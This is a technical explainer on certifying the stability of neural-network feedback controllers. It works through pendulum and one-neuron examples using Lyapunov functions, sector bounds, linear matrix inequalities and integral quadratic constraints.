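# What robust control certificates can and cannot guarantee about learned controllers

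## What does it mean to certify a learned controller?

A controller is a device or program, such as a thermostat or an aircraft's autopilot, that takes measurements from a machine and computes the next command to send to it. In a learned controller, a neural network turns the measurements into commands, and its weights come from training, often by trial and error in simulation, rather than from an engineer's formula. Such networks can balance, steer and fly machines, but nobody can tell from the weights alone whether the machine will stay under control. Robust control theory, the mathematical study of feedback when the machine is imperfectly known, offers a way to prove that it will. The proof relies on a certificate, which is a set of numbers, usually matrices, that anyone can check to confirm that the network and machine together have a stated property under stated assumptions.

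### A pendulum and a small network

*Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) works through a small example in which a neural network keeps a rod balanced upright. The rod is half a metre long with a 0.15 kg mass at the top, and a motor at the pivot can apply up to 0.7 newton-metres of torque in either direction. Every 0.02 seconds, the network takes in the rod's angle and angular velocity and outputs a torque. It has two layers of 32 units, and each unit passes a weighted sum of its inputs through tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. The weights came from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts the weights to favour those that score well.

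Control engineers call the pendulum, together with its mathematical model, the plant. The plant's state x is the list of numbers that fixes its future motion once the commands are known; here it holds the angle θ, measured from upright, and the angular velocity ω. The torque is the input u. Plant and controller, connected so that each acts on the other, form the closed loop. The simplest useful model of a plant moves in steps, numbered k, and is linear:

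x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k)

The matrix A describes how the state would evolve with the motor off, and B how the input changes it. For small leans of this pendulum, with angles in radians and a simple step-by-step approximation of the motion, the two rows are

θ(k+1) = θ(k) + 0.02 ω(k)
ω(k+1) = 0.392 θ(k) + 0.733 ω(k) + 0.533 u(k)

The term 0.392 θ represents gravity pulling the rod further over, and the factor 0.733 is the fraction of the speed that remains after friction. With the motor off, a small lean grows nearly fourfold in a second.

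An equilibrium is a state that the closed loop stays in once it gets there. For the pendulum, this is the upright, motionless position with zero torque. The equilibrium is stable (strictly, asymptotically stable) if small disturbances of the state remain small and die away. This definition doesn't specify how large a disturbance the loop can recover from, so engineers also ask about the region of attraction, the set of all starting states from which the loop returns to its equilibrium. The pendulum's region of attraction cannot include every state, because gravity exerts a torque of about 0.74 newton-metres on the rod when it is horizontal, slightly more than the motor can supply. A rod at rest more than about 72 degrees from upright will therefore fall further whatever the network does.

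### What simulation leaves open

The network can be tested in simulation, where each run follows one starting state under one sequence of disturbances for a limited time. If a thousand random runs produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below about 0.3 percent for starts and disturbances drawn the same way. This does not prove that the network is safe from every start, and the evidence is weakest when dangerous starts are rare or when the simulation omits a kind of disturbance that nobody thought to include.

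Natural tests will also miss some failures. *The birth of the global stability theory* (Kuznetsov, Lobachev and colleagues, 2021) surveys hidden oscillations, which are sustained swings that no run started close to an equilibrium will reach. Its example is a 1940s model of a damper meant to suppress flutter, the self-feeding vibration of aircraft parts. For some parameter values, runs that start near rest settle down but runs that start further out end up in a large oscillation that never stops, so an engineer who tested only small disturbances would pass the design.

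The "falling leaf", a violent coupled rolling and yawing motion, caused the loss of several F/A-18 fighters and led to a redesign of the control law. Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas compared the old and new laws in *Applications of Linear and Nonlinear Robustness Analysis Techniques*. Standard linear measures showed little difference. For instance, the rudder channel had a gain margin (the factor by which its feedback could grow before stability is lost) of 34 decibels under both laws. Analyses that kept the nonlinear terms showed that the new law was substantially more robust. Random simulations found initial states that lead to loss of control, which gave an outer bound on the region of attraction, while a Lyapunov function guaranteed a smaller region inside it. The true boundary lies between the two. Simulation can refute a claim of stability, but only a proof like the Lyapunov analysis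 can establish one.

### The logical form of a certificate

A Lyapunov function V assigns each state a number that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and lower after each step of the closed loop. If such a function exists, the state must approach the equilibrium, much as a marble in a bowl loses energy to friction and comes to rest at the bottom. We can therefore prove convergence by showing that an inequality about a single step holds at every state in the region, instead of analyzing endless trajectories.

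A worked example shows how little a certificate can consist of. Replace the network for the moment by the crudest controller that balances the rod, a restoring torque of 1.5 newton-metres per radian of lean, and take

V = 50θ² + 4θω + ω²

Substituting the pendulum's two equations shows that one step changes V by about −1.46θ² + 0.30θω − 0.38ω², which is negative for every state except the equilibrium. This calculation ignores the torque limit, but wherever V is at most 10, the lean is below 0.467 radians (about 27 degrees), so the controller never needs more than the 0.7 newton-metres available. Since V only falls, a state that starts in this region, an ellipse E in the plane of angle and velocity, stays in it. E is therefore guaranteed to be part of the region of attraction.

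So far the proof covers only the linear model. In the real pendulum, gravity pulls in proportion to sin θ, which is slightly less than θ. Yin and colleagues kept the difference as an explicit modelling error, which is between 0 and 8.7 percent of θ for leans up to 0.73 radians. Suppose gravity in the example is weaker than modelled by any fraction in that range, possibly a different one at each step. For a given state, the value of V after the step is a convex function of this fraction (its graph curves upward), so it is largest at either 0 or 8.7 percent. V decreases over the step at both of these values, so it also decreases for every fraction between them. Checking the two values therefore covers every pendulum whose modelling error stays in this range, including the one with the true sine.

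The class of modelling errors and disturbances that a proof allows for is its uncertainty set, written Δ. With it the general form of a certificate can be written out:

For every modelling error and disturbance in Δ, and for every starting state in E, the closed loop has the stated property.

In this section the property is return to the equilibrium. Yin and colleagues define the robust region of attraction as the starting states from which the loop returns for every perturbation in the set. Everything the proof assumes is in Δ, E and the model around them. If the real motor responds late and Δ contains no delays, the proof is still correct but does not apply to that motor. Failure to find a certificate is weak evidence of instability, because the loop may be stable and V may have the wrong shape.

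### Finding a certificate and checking one

In the example V came ready-made. In practice a computer has to find it, and that is possible because of the way the unknowns enter. Write V as xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix (here with rows 50, 2 and 2, 1) and xᵀ is the state written as a row. Write the closed loop as x(k+1) = Fx(k). The two requirements on V then become

P is positive definite, and FᵀPF − P is negative definite.

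A symmetric matrix P is positive definite if xᵀPx is positive for every nonzero x, or equivalently if all its eigenvalues are positive. It is negative definite if they are all negative. We can therefore check a certificate by computing eigenvalues. In the example, those of P are about 0.9 and 50.1, and those of FᵀPF − P are about −1.49 and −0.36, so the first matrix is positive definite and the second is negative definite, as required. Anyone checking the certificate has to trust the model, the theorem and some arithmetic, but not the training run that produced the controller or the software that produced P.

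Finding P is harder, but both requirements are linear in its entries, which are never squared or multiplied together. Such a requirement is called a linear matrix inequality, or LMI. Any weighted average of two matrices that satisfy an LMI also satisfies it, so the set of solutions is convex and a search cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. A semidefinite program, or SDP, is the problem of finding the solution to a set of LMIs that minimises or maximises a linear function. For the pendulum, Yin and colleagues minimised the sum of P's diagonal entries, because a smaller P gives a wider ellipse xᵀPx ≤ 1 and so a larger guaranteed region. Solvers work with rounded numbers, and one remedy Yin and colleagues give is to require negativity by a small margin, a millionth in their case.

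The analysis so far assumes that the controller is given. Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026) point out in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* that the test is an LMI only when the controller's weights are fixed. If a program searches for the weights and P together, the unknowns multiply one another and the problem is no longer convex.

### From steam governors to neural networks

The mathematics is much older than neural networks. Kuznetsov and colleagues report that by 1868 Watt governors were regulating about 75,000 steam engines in England alone, often unstably and with frequent accidents. Around 1890 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced Lyapunov functions and the continuous-time counterpart of the inequality above. Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues (1994), in *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory*, count that counterpart as the first LMI.

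Lyapunov's inequality settles whether a linear system is stable. Real control loops also contain nonlinear components, such as valves that stick and motors that saturate. In 1944, Anatolii Lur'e and V. N. Postnikov studied a linear system in feedback with one such component. Their work led to the absolute stability problem, which is to find conditions under which the loop is stable for every nonlinearity in a given class. Turner (2021), in *Zames-Falb Multipliers*, remarks that this is in essence a robust control problem, with the nonlinearity in the role of Δ.

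Suppose that the component's graph lies between two straight lines through the origin, a condition known as a sector bound. In 1949 Mark Aizerman asked whether it is enough to replace the component by each straight line between those two and check that every resulting linear loop is stable. Nikolai Krasovsky showed with a counterexample in 1952 that this check is not enough. In 1957 Rudolf Kalman proposed a version that also restricts the slope of the graph, but it is false too, and some of the counterexamples are hidden oscillations. This is why the pendulum example above needed one function V that falls for every permitted strength of gravity. Testing each strength separately, with its own V, would not have shown what happens when the effective strength changes as the rod moves.

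Around 1960, Vasile Popov's criterion and, soon after it, the circle criterion gave engineers sound tests for absolute stability based on a plot of the linear part's frequency response. Vladimir Yakubovich and Kalman then connected such plots to the existence of Lyapunov functions. Engineers could use the tests without computers, but Boyd and colleagues note that the tests did not extend usefully to loops with more than one nonlinearity. Two developments in the 1980s overcame this limit. In 1982, E. S. Pyatnitskii and V. I. Skorodinskii recast the problem with several nonlinearities as a convex search over linear matrix inequalities (LMIs), and in 1988 Yurii Nesterov and Arkadii Nemirovskii developed interior-point methods, which solve such problems fast.

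*System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (Megretski and Rantzer, 1997) brought the older criteria into one framework, building on an idea of Yakubovich's. Integral quadratic constraints, or IQCs, describe a component that is hard to analyze by inequalities on its input and output signals, added up over time. An earlier report under the same title (Megretski and Rantzer, 1995) shows how much depends on the choice of inequality. For one feedback loop with a saturating actuator, the circle criterion proves stability for feedback gains up to about 8.12, and Popov's criterion up to about 8.90. A third test, by George Zames and Peter Falb, also uses the fact that the saturation curve is symmetric and never decreases. It proves stability for every positive gain, so the lower limits came from the first two tests and not from the loop itself.

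A neural network fits this theory almost without alteration. Inside the pendulum's controller, every operation is a multiplication by fixed weights or an addition, except for the 64 evaluations of tanh. Pull those 64 functions out into one block, and what remains, weights and linear plant model together, is a single linear system. The closed loop is then Lur'e's problem with 64 nonlinearities instead of one, plus the motor's saturation and the small error in the sine. Calafiore and El Ghaoui write the same structure as

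η = φ(Wη + Uy + b), u = Ky + Vη + d

Here y is the measurement, η is the vector of all the units' outputs, φ applies the activation function to each entry, and the other letters are trained weights (V is now a weight matrix, not a Lyapunov function). Ordinary layered networks are the special case in which W only connects earlier layers to later ones.

In the 1944 setting, Lur'e's successors had to allow for a whole class of nonlinearities because they did not know their valve exactly. We know tanh exactly, but the proof deliberately discards most of that knowledge and keeps only inequalities that tanh satisfies, because an LMI can use these. Tight bounds hold near zero, where tanh is almost a straight line, but fail far out, where it is flat. A proof limited to a region around zero can therefore use the tight bounds. *A Lyapunov-Based Perspective on Absolute Stability* (Scholl, 2026) identifies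 this ability to yield a regional result from bounds that hold only locally as the main advantage of the Lyapunov approach over IQC theory, which is otherwise more far-reaching.

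## How does a sector bound make a neural network checkable?

To include a network's activation functions in a linear matrix inequality, Yin and colleagues replace each function with a sector bound. We illustrate the method with a single-neuron controller, which is small enough to check every number by hand. The theorem for full networks follows the same steps with matrices.

### A controller with one neuron

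Consider a plant with one state, x⁺ = 1.2x + u, where x⁺ is the state one step later. Without control, the state grows by 20 percent at every step. The controller is u = −0.8 tanh(x). Close to zero, tanh(x) nearly equals x, so the closed loop behaves like x⁺ = 0.4x and the state shrinks quickly. Far from zero, tanh(x) levels off at ±1, so the controller can push back by at most 0.8, which is too little to stop the growth. The growth and the control balance where 0.2x = 0.8 tanh(x), at x ≈ ±4.00. The true region of attraction is therefore |x| < 4.00, and we can compare the certificate with it.

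Write w for the neuron's output, tanh(x), and try V = Px² as a Lyapunov function. One step of the closed loop changes V by

P(1.2x − 0.8w)² − Px² = P(0.44x² − 1.92xw + 0.64w²)

If x and w were unrelated numbers, this could be positive; w = 0 gives 0.44Px². The proof needs a fact that ties w to x, and the fact must be quadratic to fit into an LMI. A sector bound supplies one. For a function φ in the sector [α, β], where α and β are the slopes of the two lines, the bound is a single inequality, an example of a quadratic constraint:

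(φ(ν) − αν)(βν − φ(ν)) ≥ 0

The sector is global if this holds for every input ν. The activation functions tanh and ReLU both lie in the global sector [0, 1]. ReLU passes positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

The global sector cannot establish stability in our example. Its lower edge is the line w = 0, which corresponds to a controller that does nothing and leaves the growth factor at 1.2. A stability proof based on this sector would have to hold for every controller in it, including this one, whose loop is unstable.

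Tanh only comes near that lower edge far from zero, however. If |x| ≤ 3.32, the graph of tanh stays above the line of slope tanh(3.32)/3.32 ≈ 0.3, so on this interval tanh satisfies the local sector [0.3, 1]. The product (w − 0.3x)(x − w) is then never negative. Set P = 1 and add 1.6 times this product to the change in V:

(0.44x² − 1.92xw + 0.64w²) + 1.6(w − 0.3x)(x − w) = −0.04x² + 0.16xw − 0.96w²

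The matrix of the right-hand side has rows (−0.04, 0.08) and (0.08, −0.96). Its eigenvalues are about −0.03 and −0.97, so it is negative definite and the sum is negative for every nonzero pair (x, w), whether or not tanh can produce it. For the pairs that tanh produces, the added product is zero or positive, so the change in V must be negative. Control theorists call this step the S-procedure. The factor 1.6 is 2λ, where λ = 0.8 is the weight, or multiplier, that a solver would compute together with P.

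The same algebra shows why the solver cannot find a certificate with the global sector. When α = 0, the product has no x² term, so the top left entry of the matrix is 0.44P for every λ. This entry is positive, and a matrix with a positive diagonal entry cannot be negative definite.

V falls at every nonzero state with |x| ≤ 3.32, so a state that starts in this interval stays in it and converges to zero. Widening the interval lowers the bottom edge of the sector:

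| Interval for x | Local sector | Growth factor at the lower edge | Stability proved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | [0.76, 1] | 0.59 | yes |
| −2 to 2 | [0.48, 1] | 0.81 | yes |
| −3.32 to 3.32 | [0.30, 1] | 0.96 | yes |
| −3.9 to 3.9 | [0.256, 1] | 0.995 | yes |
| −4 to 4 | [0.2498, 1] | 1.0001 | no |

The test succeeds if the lower slope is above 0.25, because 1.2 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 1. Tanh reaches that slope at x ≈ 4.00, the edge of the true region of attraction, so the certified region approaches the true one as the interval widens. Scholl studies the general form of this threshold for continuous-time systems, asking how small the lower slope can be, for a fixed upper slope, before no proof of stability exists. We should not expect such a close match in larger problems, because V has only one possible shape when there is one state, and the S-procedure loses nothing when there is one neuron.

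### Many neurons

For a full network, let v be the vector of all the activation functions' inputs and w the vector of their outputs. The linear remainder of the network is then a single matrix N, built from the weights and biases:

(u, v) = N(x, w, 1), w = φ(v)

Each neuron has its own sector [αᵢ, βᵢ] and weight λᵢ ≥ 0. If every neuron satisfies its sector inequality, the weighted sum of these inequalities also holds. The solver can choose large weights for the neurons that matter for stability and weights near zero for the rest.

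Biases complicate this slightly, because a neuron's input at equilibrium, ν*, may not be zero. The two lines must then pass through (ν*, φ(ν*)) instead of the origin, which gives an offset sector. For a tanh neuron with ν* = 0.5 and inputs between −0.5 and 1.5, the lower slope is about 0.44, the slope of the flatter of the two chords from the equilibrium point to the ends of the curve. The upper slope can be 1, as before, or about 0.94 if we compute it exactly.

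To use local sectors, we need to know how far each neuron's input can move, and a neuron deep in the network takes its input from other neurons. Yin and colleagues solve this with interval bound propagation, a procedure from machine-learning work on verifiably robust networks. The user chooses intervals only for the inputs of the first layer. Since tanh is increasing, each first-layer output lies between the values of tanh at the two ends of its interval. Let cⱼ be the midpoint of output j's range and rⱼ half its width. A second-layer neuron with weights yⱼ and bias b then has an input between

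Σ yⱼcⱼ + b − Σ |yⱼ|rⱼ and Σ yⱼcⱼ + b + Σ |yⱼ|rⱼ

Repeating this layer by layer gives an interval, and hence a local sector, for every neuron. This takes little more computation than running the network twice. *Imitation Learning with Safety and L2 Stability Certificates for Boundary Control* (2025), which certifies a controller for a reaction-diffusion process, starts instead from limits on the plant's state and propagates them through the layers.

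That paper describes the resulting ranges as the tightest possible. This is true of a single layer whose inputs vary independently, but it can fail in deeper layers. Suppose two first-layer neurons have inputs between −1 and 1, so that their outputs lie between −0.76 and 0.76, and a second-layer neuron weights them by 0.5 and −0.5. Interval propagation gives the second-layer neuron an input range of −0.76 to 0.76. But if the two first-layer neurons receive the same signal, their contributions cancel and the true input is always zero. Interval propagation can't account for this because it keeps only the range of each output, not the relation between them. According to *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026), finding the smallest valid intervals is in general an intractable nonconvex problem. Methods between interval propagation and exact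 computation propagate linear bounds, geometric sets or polynomials through the network, with varying trade-offs between accuracy and running time.

### The theorem and its proof

By this stage the αᵢ and βᵢ are fixed numbers, which keeps the problem linear in its unknowns. The theorem asks for a positive definite matrix P and nonnegative weights λᵢ that satisfy two conditions. Measure every signal from its equilibrium value and write V(x) = xᵀPx. The first condition is that, for every nonzero pair (x, w),

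V(x⁺) − V(x) + 2 Σ λᵢ(wᵢ − αᵢvᵢ)(βᵢvᵢ − wᵢ) < 0

Both x⁺ and v are linear functions of x and w, so the left side is a quadratic form, and the condition says that its matrix is negative definite. For a two-state plant and 64 neurons the matrix is 66 by 66, and the unknowns are the three distinct entries of P and the 64 weights. (The pendulum itself needs further terms for the motor's torque limit and the sine.)

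The second condition keeps the state where the local sectors are valid. For each first-layer neuron i, with weights Wᵢ (a row of the first weight matrix) and an interval of half-width δᵢ around its equilibrium input, it requires

WᵢP⁻¹Wᵢᵀ ≤ δᵢ²

The left side is the square of the largest value that Wᵢx takes on the ellipsoid E, the set where xᵀPx ≤ 1. The condition therefore means that no state in E can push a first-layer input out of its interval. It contains the inverse of P, which is not linear in P, but it is equivalent to an LMI requiring that the matrix with rows (δᵢ², Wᵢ) and (Wᵢᵀ, P) have no negative eigenvalues.

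In the one-neuron example, W = 1 and δ = 3.32, so the condition becomes P ≥ 1/3.32² ≈ 0.091. Setting P = 1 satisfies it but limits E to the interval |x| ≤ 1. Dividing both P and λ by 3.32² widens E to |x| ≤ 3.32. The first condition still holds because every entry of the test matrix shrinks by the same factor. In larger problems, a solver makes this adjustment when it searches for the smallest suitable P.

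Yin and colleagues prove stability one time step at a time. This avoids a circular argument in which V falls because the sectors hold, the sectors hold because the state is in E, and the state stays in E because V falls. Suppose the state is in E at step k. By the second condition, every first-layer input lies in its chosen interval. Interval propagation then places every deeper neuron's input in its own interval, so all the sector inequalities hold at this step and their weighted sum is at least zero. The first condition then implies that V falls. V was at most 1 before the step, so it is at most 1 afterwards, and the state is still in E at step k + 1. The same argument applies to every later step. Because the first condition is strict, V falls each time by at least a fixed multiple of the squared distance from equilibrium, so the state must converge to the equilibrium. The equilibrium is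 therefore stable, and E is part of its region of attraction.

The theorem assumes that the network receives the whole state. If it receives only a measurement Cx, Yin and colleagues replace the first weight matrix W¹ with W¹C in the matrix N, and the analysis is otherwise much the same.

If the sectors are global, the second condition is unnecessary. Calafiore and El Ghaoui prove such a result and also bound the speed of convergence. They replace V(x⁺) − V(x) in the first condition with V(x⁺) − ρ²V(x), where ρ is below 1, and conclude that from any starting state, each step multiplies V by at most ρ². But the sector [0, 1] always allows a neuron's output to be zero, so the condition must also hold when every neuron outputs zero. The plant must therefore be stable without the neurons, either by itself or with a linear feedback term that bypasses them.

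This restriction is serious for ReLU networks because local sectors do not help as they do with tanh. If a ReLU neuron's input is zero at equilibrium, its slope is 0 on one side and 1 on the other, so its sector is [0, 1] however narrow the interval. Two ReLU neurons can produce u = −0.8x exactly, one handling positive states and the other negative. This controller stabilises the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u from every starting state, but the sector test cannot prove it. A proof needs tighter constraints specific to ReLU.

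### Choosing the interval

The user has to choose the first-layer intervals before running the solver. Narrower intervals give tighter sectors, which make the first condition easier to satisfy, but they also confine E to a smaller part of the state space. If the intervals are too wide, no P and λ satisfy the conditions. Yin and colleagues suggest using one half-width δ for all first-layer neurons, solving the problem for a range of δ values, and keeping the value that gives the largest ellipsoid.

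Their pendulum certificate uses δ = 0.1. On this short interval, the local sector of tanh is [0.997, 1], so the first layer is within about 0.3 percent of linear throughout the certified region. In their other example, a network of the same size steers a car travelling at 28 metres per second, and the analysis allows for a steering limit and actuator errors. With sector bounds alone, the conditions have a solution up to δ = 0.67, where the first-layer sector is [0.87, 1]. Adding information about the slope of tanh raises this limit to 1.4, so the sector description, not the car, caused the limit of 0.67.

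Both certificates therefore cover regions where the first-layer neurons stay well short of saturating. The certificates are still nontrivial, because the intervals can widen in the second layer and the proof must cover every combination of slopes within the sectors. However, we can learn little from such certificates about how the network behaves when its neurons saturate.

Later work uses almost the same construction. *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (2025) applies offset local sectors and interval propagation to controllers that take measurements at irregular times. It uses local sectors because they yield a larger certified region. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) applies the same neuron-by-neuron sectors and S-procedure to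 controllers that regulate the frequency of small power grids.

### One sector for the whole network

The neuron-by-neuron test needs an unknown weight for every neuron and a matrix that grows with the network. Montazeri Hedesh and Siami (2024), in *Ensuring Both Positivity and Stability Using Sector-Bounded Nonlinearity*, avoid both by putting a single sector around the entire network. Their bound applies to networks without biases. For activation functions in the sector [0, 1], they replace every weight by its absolute value and multiply the layers' matrices together. If Γ is the product and π the network, then for every input z without negative entries

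−Γz ≤ π(z) ≤ Γz

This holds because no neuron's output exceeds its input in absolute value, so only the weights can make the signal grow from layer to layer.

They use the bound for positive systems, whose states never become negative if they start nonnegative, as in models of populations. Aizerman's conjecture, which is false in general, is true for these systems, as Drummond, Guiver and Turner proved. It is therefore enough to check the linear loops at the two edges of the sector. Let the plant be ẋ = Ax + Bu in continuous time, where ẋ is the rate of change of x, with measurement y = Cx and no negative entries in B or C. The test has two parts:

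1. A − BΓC has no negative entries off its diagonal, which keeps the state nonnegative.
2. All eigenvalues of A + BΓC have negative real parts.

If both conditions hold, the closed loop converges exponentially from every nonnegative state. The loop with the linear controller u = Γy is stable, and the network never increases a nonnegative state faster than that controller would.

The test doesn't require solving a semidefinite program. On a two-state plant with a three-layer network of 10, 10 and 1 neurons, it took 0.000025 seconds, compared with 0.68 seconds for the method of Yin and colleagues. With a network of 10, 15, 15 and 1 neurons, the time barely changed.

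It also proves much less, because the sector is symmetric about zero and so always includes the controller that does nothing. The test can therefore pass only if the plant is already stable without control. The plant in the published example is stable, with eigenvalues of about −3.3 and −6.7, so the certificate shows that the network does not destabilise it. The pendulum needs a proof that the network stabilises it. Much of the loss comes from taking absolute values, which discards the sign of the feedback. For the controller −0.8 tanh(x), the method gives the sector [−0.8, 0.8], but the true sector is [−0.8, 0].

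Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Stability Analysis of Positive Lur'e System with Neural Network Feedback*, tried to measure how loose this sector is. For a three-state plant, they report guaranteed stability while an error in one entry of A stays below 2.04, though in simulation the loop became unstable only at 3.15. The 2.04 figure is doubtful because the example does not meet the theorem's condition. With the printed matrices and the stated sector of ±0.91, A + BΓC has no negative entries off its diagonal and every row has a positive sum, so it cannot be stable.

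A local version removes the need for a stable plant. In *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and Siami (2025) limit the measurement to an interval and carry upper and lower slopes through the layers, keeping the sign of each neuron's input wherever its range does not cross zero. The resulting sector can lie entirely on one side of zero. Their two-state example is unstable without control, and the conditions hold if the network's sector lies within [−3, −1.276], which it does for measurements from 0 to 12.2. The state must also stay in the set where the sector is valid, as with the ellipsoid E. After allowing for this, they certify every nonnegative starting state whose measurement is at most 5.12.

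The calculation took 0.0005 seconds, compared with 1.03 seconds for the method of Yin and colleagues, and the authors also report a larger region. The size comparison somewhat favours the faster method, because its region contains only nonnegative states while the ellipsoid covers states of every sign. A third method in the paper gives the largest region, in 5.45 seconds, but it checks only sampled points on the region's boundary to see whether V decreases. Unless something rules out V failing to decrease between those points, the result is an estimate, not a certificate.

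Montazeri and Siami (2025), in *Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks*, extend the local sector to plants with time delays and uncertain matrix entries. They compared their method with a neuron-by-neuron test adapted to the same problem. Their method certified both delay settings in about 0.00005 seconds each, while the neuron-by-neuron test failed to certify one and took 2.22 seconds on the other. The extension also allows biases, but it bounds their effect by dividing each bias by the smallest measurement in the interval. The sector therefore widens without limit as that measurement approaches zero, where the equilibrium is. The network in their example has no biases.

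All of these results require the state to stay nonnegative. The pendulum's state does not in the coordinates used so far, because the angular velocity is negative when the rod returns from a positive lean. For plants like this one, the neuron-by-neuron sectors and the semidefinite program are still necessary.

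## How do integral quadratic constraints account for modelling errors?

The sector test replaces each neuron with an inequality but takes the plant's matrices A and B as exact. Real plants differ from their models. A motor delivers slightly more or less torque than commanded, and a linear model leaves out fast vibrations, delays and nonlinear terms such as the sine in the pendulum's equation. Robust control theory treats these errors much as the sector test treats neurons. It moves the error into a separate component Δ, which receives a signal p from the known part of the loop and returns a signal q. It then describes Δ only by a quadratic inequality that p and q satisfy.

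### A gain error in the one-neuron example

Take the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u with the controller u = −0.8 tanh(x), and suppose that the actuator delivers anything from 90 to 110 percent of the command, possibly a different percentage at each step. The plant becomes

x⁺ = 1.2x + u + q, where q = δu and |δ| ≤ 0.1

Here p is the command u. The proof uses only the bound q² ≤ 0.01u², which can be written as 0.0064w² − q² ≥ 0 with w = tanh(x).

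The worst case is an actuator that always delivers 90 percent of the commanded input. Growth and control then balance where 0.2x = 0.72 tanh(x), at x ≈ ±3.59, so no valid certificate can cover a region larger than |x| < 3.59, compared with |x| < 4.00 for an exact actuator.

To find a certificate, keep the earlier choices (the interval |x| ≤ 3.32, the sector [0.3, 1], P = 1 and the sector weight 1.6) and give the new inequality a weight of 45. Adding both weighted terms to the change in V gives

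(1.2x − 0.8w + q)² − x² + 1.6(w − 0.3x)(x − w) + 45(0.0064w² − q²)
= −0.04x² + 0.16xw − 0.672w² + 2.4xq − 1.6wq − 44q²

The eigenvalues of the corresponding 3 by 3 matrix are about −0.002, −0.66 and −44. All are negative, so V decreases whatever the actuator does within its limits. Without the gain error, the eigenvalue nearest zero was −0.03, so the error removes most of the margin. With other weights, the interval can widen until the lower slope of the sector reaches 0.2/0.72 ≈ 0.278, at x ≈ 3.59, so the certified region again approaches the true one. For an error of ±20 percent, the same calculation gives a limit of about 3.19.

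### Errors with memory

A gain error acts immediately, but many errors have memory. A motor takes time to build up torque, so q(k) depends on earlier commands as well as on p(k). The inequality q² ≤ 0.01p² can then fail at a single step, because the effect of an old command may continue after the current command has dropped to zero. For a component that never returns more than a hundredth of the energy it has received, a statement about totals remains true:

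Σ (0.01p(k)² − q(k)²) ≥ 0, summed from k = 0 to N, for every N

This is an integral quadratic constraint, or IQC. The name comes from continuous time, where the sum is an integral.

The certificate above covers these errors too, without a change to any number. When its inequality is summed over steps 0 to N, the changes in V reduce to V(x(N+1)) − V(x(0)), and the weighted totals are never negative, so V never rises above its starting value. It can, however, rise from one step to the next. For example, if Δ returns a tenth of each command five steps late and the loop starts at x = 1, the state shrinks to 0.019 by step 5, when the delayed fraction of the first command arrives and pushes it to −0.053. V is then more than seven times larger than one step before, though still far below its initial value of 1. Iannelli, Seiler and Marcos point out in *Estimating the region of attraction of uncertain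 systems with Integral Quadratic Constraints* that V is therefore not strictly a Lyapunov function, although it serves the same purpose.

Totals of p² and q² are still a coarse description of some errors. Consider a command that reaches the motor d steps late, where d is unknown but at most D. The error is the difference between the command that arrives and the one just sent, q(k) = p(k−d) − p(k). If the command alternates in sign at every step, this error can be twice as large as the command. If the command changes slowly, the delay hardly matters. A better inequality therefore compares the error with the change in the command:

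Σ (D²(p(k) − p(k−1))² − q(k)²) ≥ 0

It holds because q(k) is a sum of at most D successive changes. To evaluate each term, the proof has to remember p(k−1), and for this it uses a filter, a small linear system with its own state ψ:

ψ(k+1) = A_ψ ψ(k) + B₁p(k) + B₂q(k), ψ(0) = 0
r(k) = C_ψ ψ(k) + D₁p(k) + D₂q(k)

A component satisfies the IQC defined by this filter and a symmetric matrix M if Σ r(k)ᵀM r(k) ≥ 0 for every input signal p and every N. In the delay example, ψ(k) is p(k−1), the two entries of r are p(k) − ψ(k) and q(k), and M has D² and −1 on its diagonal. The filter exists only in the proof, not in the machine or its controller. A sector bound is the special case in which the filter has no state and every term of the sum is nonnegative. *Analysis and Design of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (Lessard, Recht and Packard, 2014) calls such a constraint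 pointwise.

### Hard and soft constraints

An IQC is hard if the sum is nonnegative at every finite N, as in the definition above. It is soft if only the infinite sum is guaranteed to be nonnegative, for signals with finite total energy. A one-step delay, q(k) = p(k−1), satisfies one of each kind. The constraint Σ(p² − q²) ≥ 0 is hard because the energy that has left the delay by any step N can't exceed the energy that has entered. The constraint Σ(q² − p²) ≥ 0 is soft. It holds over infinite time because all the energy eventually comes out, but the sum up to step N is −p(N)² because the value p(N) has entered and not yet left.

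The difference matters because the local sectors are valid only while the state is in the ellipsoid E. To show that the state is still in E at step N + 1, the proof needs the total up to step N to be nonnegative. With a soft constraint, that total may be negative, so V may exceed 1 and the state may leave E. The sector inequalities then no longer hold, and the proof fails even if the total would later have become nonnegative. Iannelli and colleagues argue by contradiction. If a trajectory leaves the region, there is a first moment when it reaches the boundary, and every inequality in the proof is valid up to that moment. A hard IQC then implies that V is lower at the boundary than at the start, which is impossible.

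The proof of Megretski and Rantzer's 1997 theorem avoids this difficulty by scaling Δ up gradually from zero to its full size and showing that stability is never lost along the way. Seiler, Packard and Balas observe in *A Dissipation Inequality Formulation for Stability Analysis with Integral Quadratic Constraints* that the constraints this proof needs hold, in general, only over infinite time. As a result, the theorem bounds whole signals but does not show where the state is at a given step, so it cannot by itself justify sectors that hold only near the equilibrium.

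That theorem also states each constraint using a matrix Π(ω), called the multiplier, at every frequency ω. A step-by-step proof can use Π once it is factorised into a filter and a matrix M. Many such factorisations exist, and the same multiplier can give a hard constraint with one and only a soft constraint with another. According to *An Overview of Integral Quadratic Constraints for Delayed Nonlinear and Parameter-Varying Systems* (2015), a hard factorisation exists whenever the block of Π that multiplies p is positive and the block that multiplies q is negative at all frequencies.

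The bound Σ(0.01p² − q²) ≥ 0 shows why these signs help. Suppose it holds over infinite time. If we set p to zero after step N, the outputs q up to step N stay the same, because they don't depend on future inputs to Δ. Each later term is −q², which can only lower the total. Since the final total is nonnegative, the total at step N must be too. *Scaled Graph Containment for Feedback Stability* (2026) proves that soft and hard constraints are equivalent for constant multipliers with this sign pattern.

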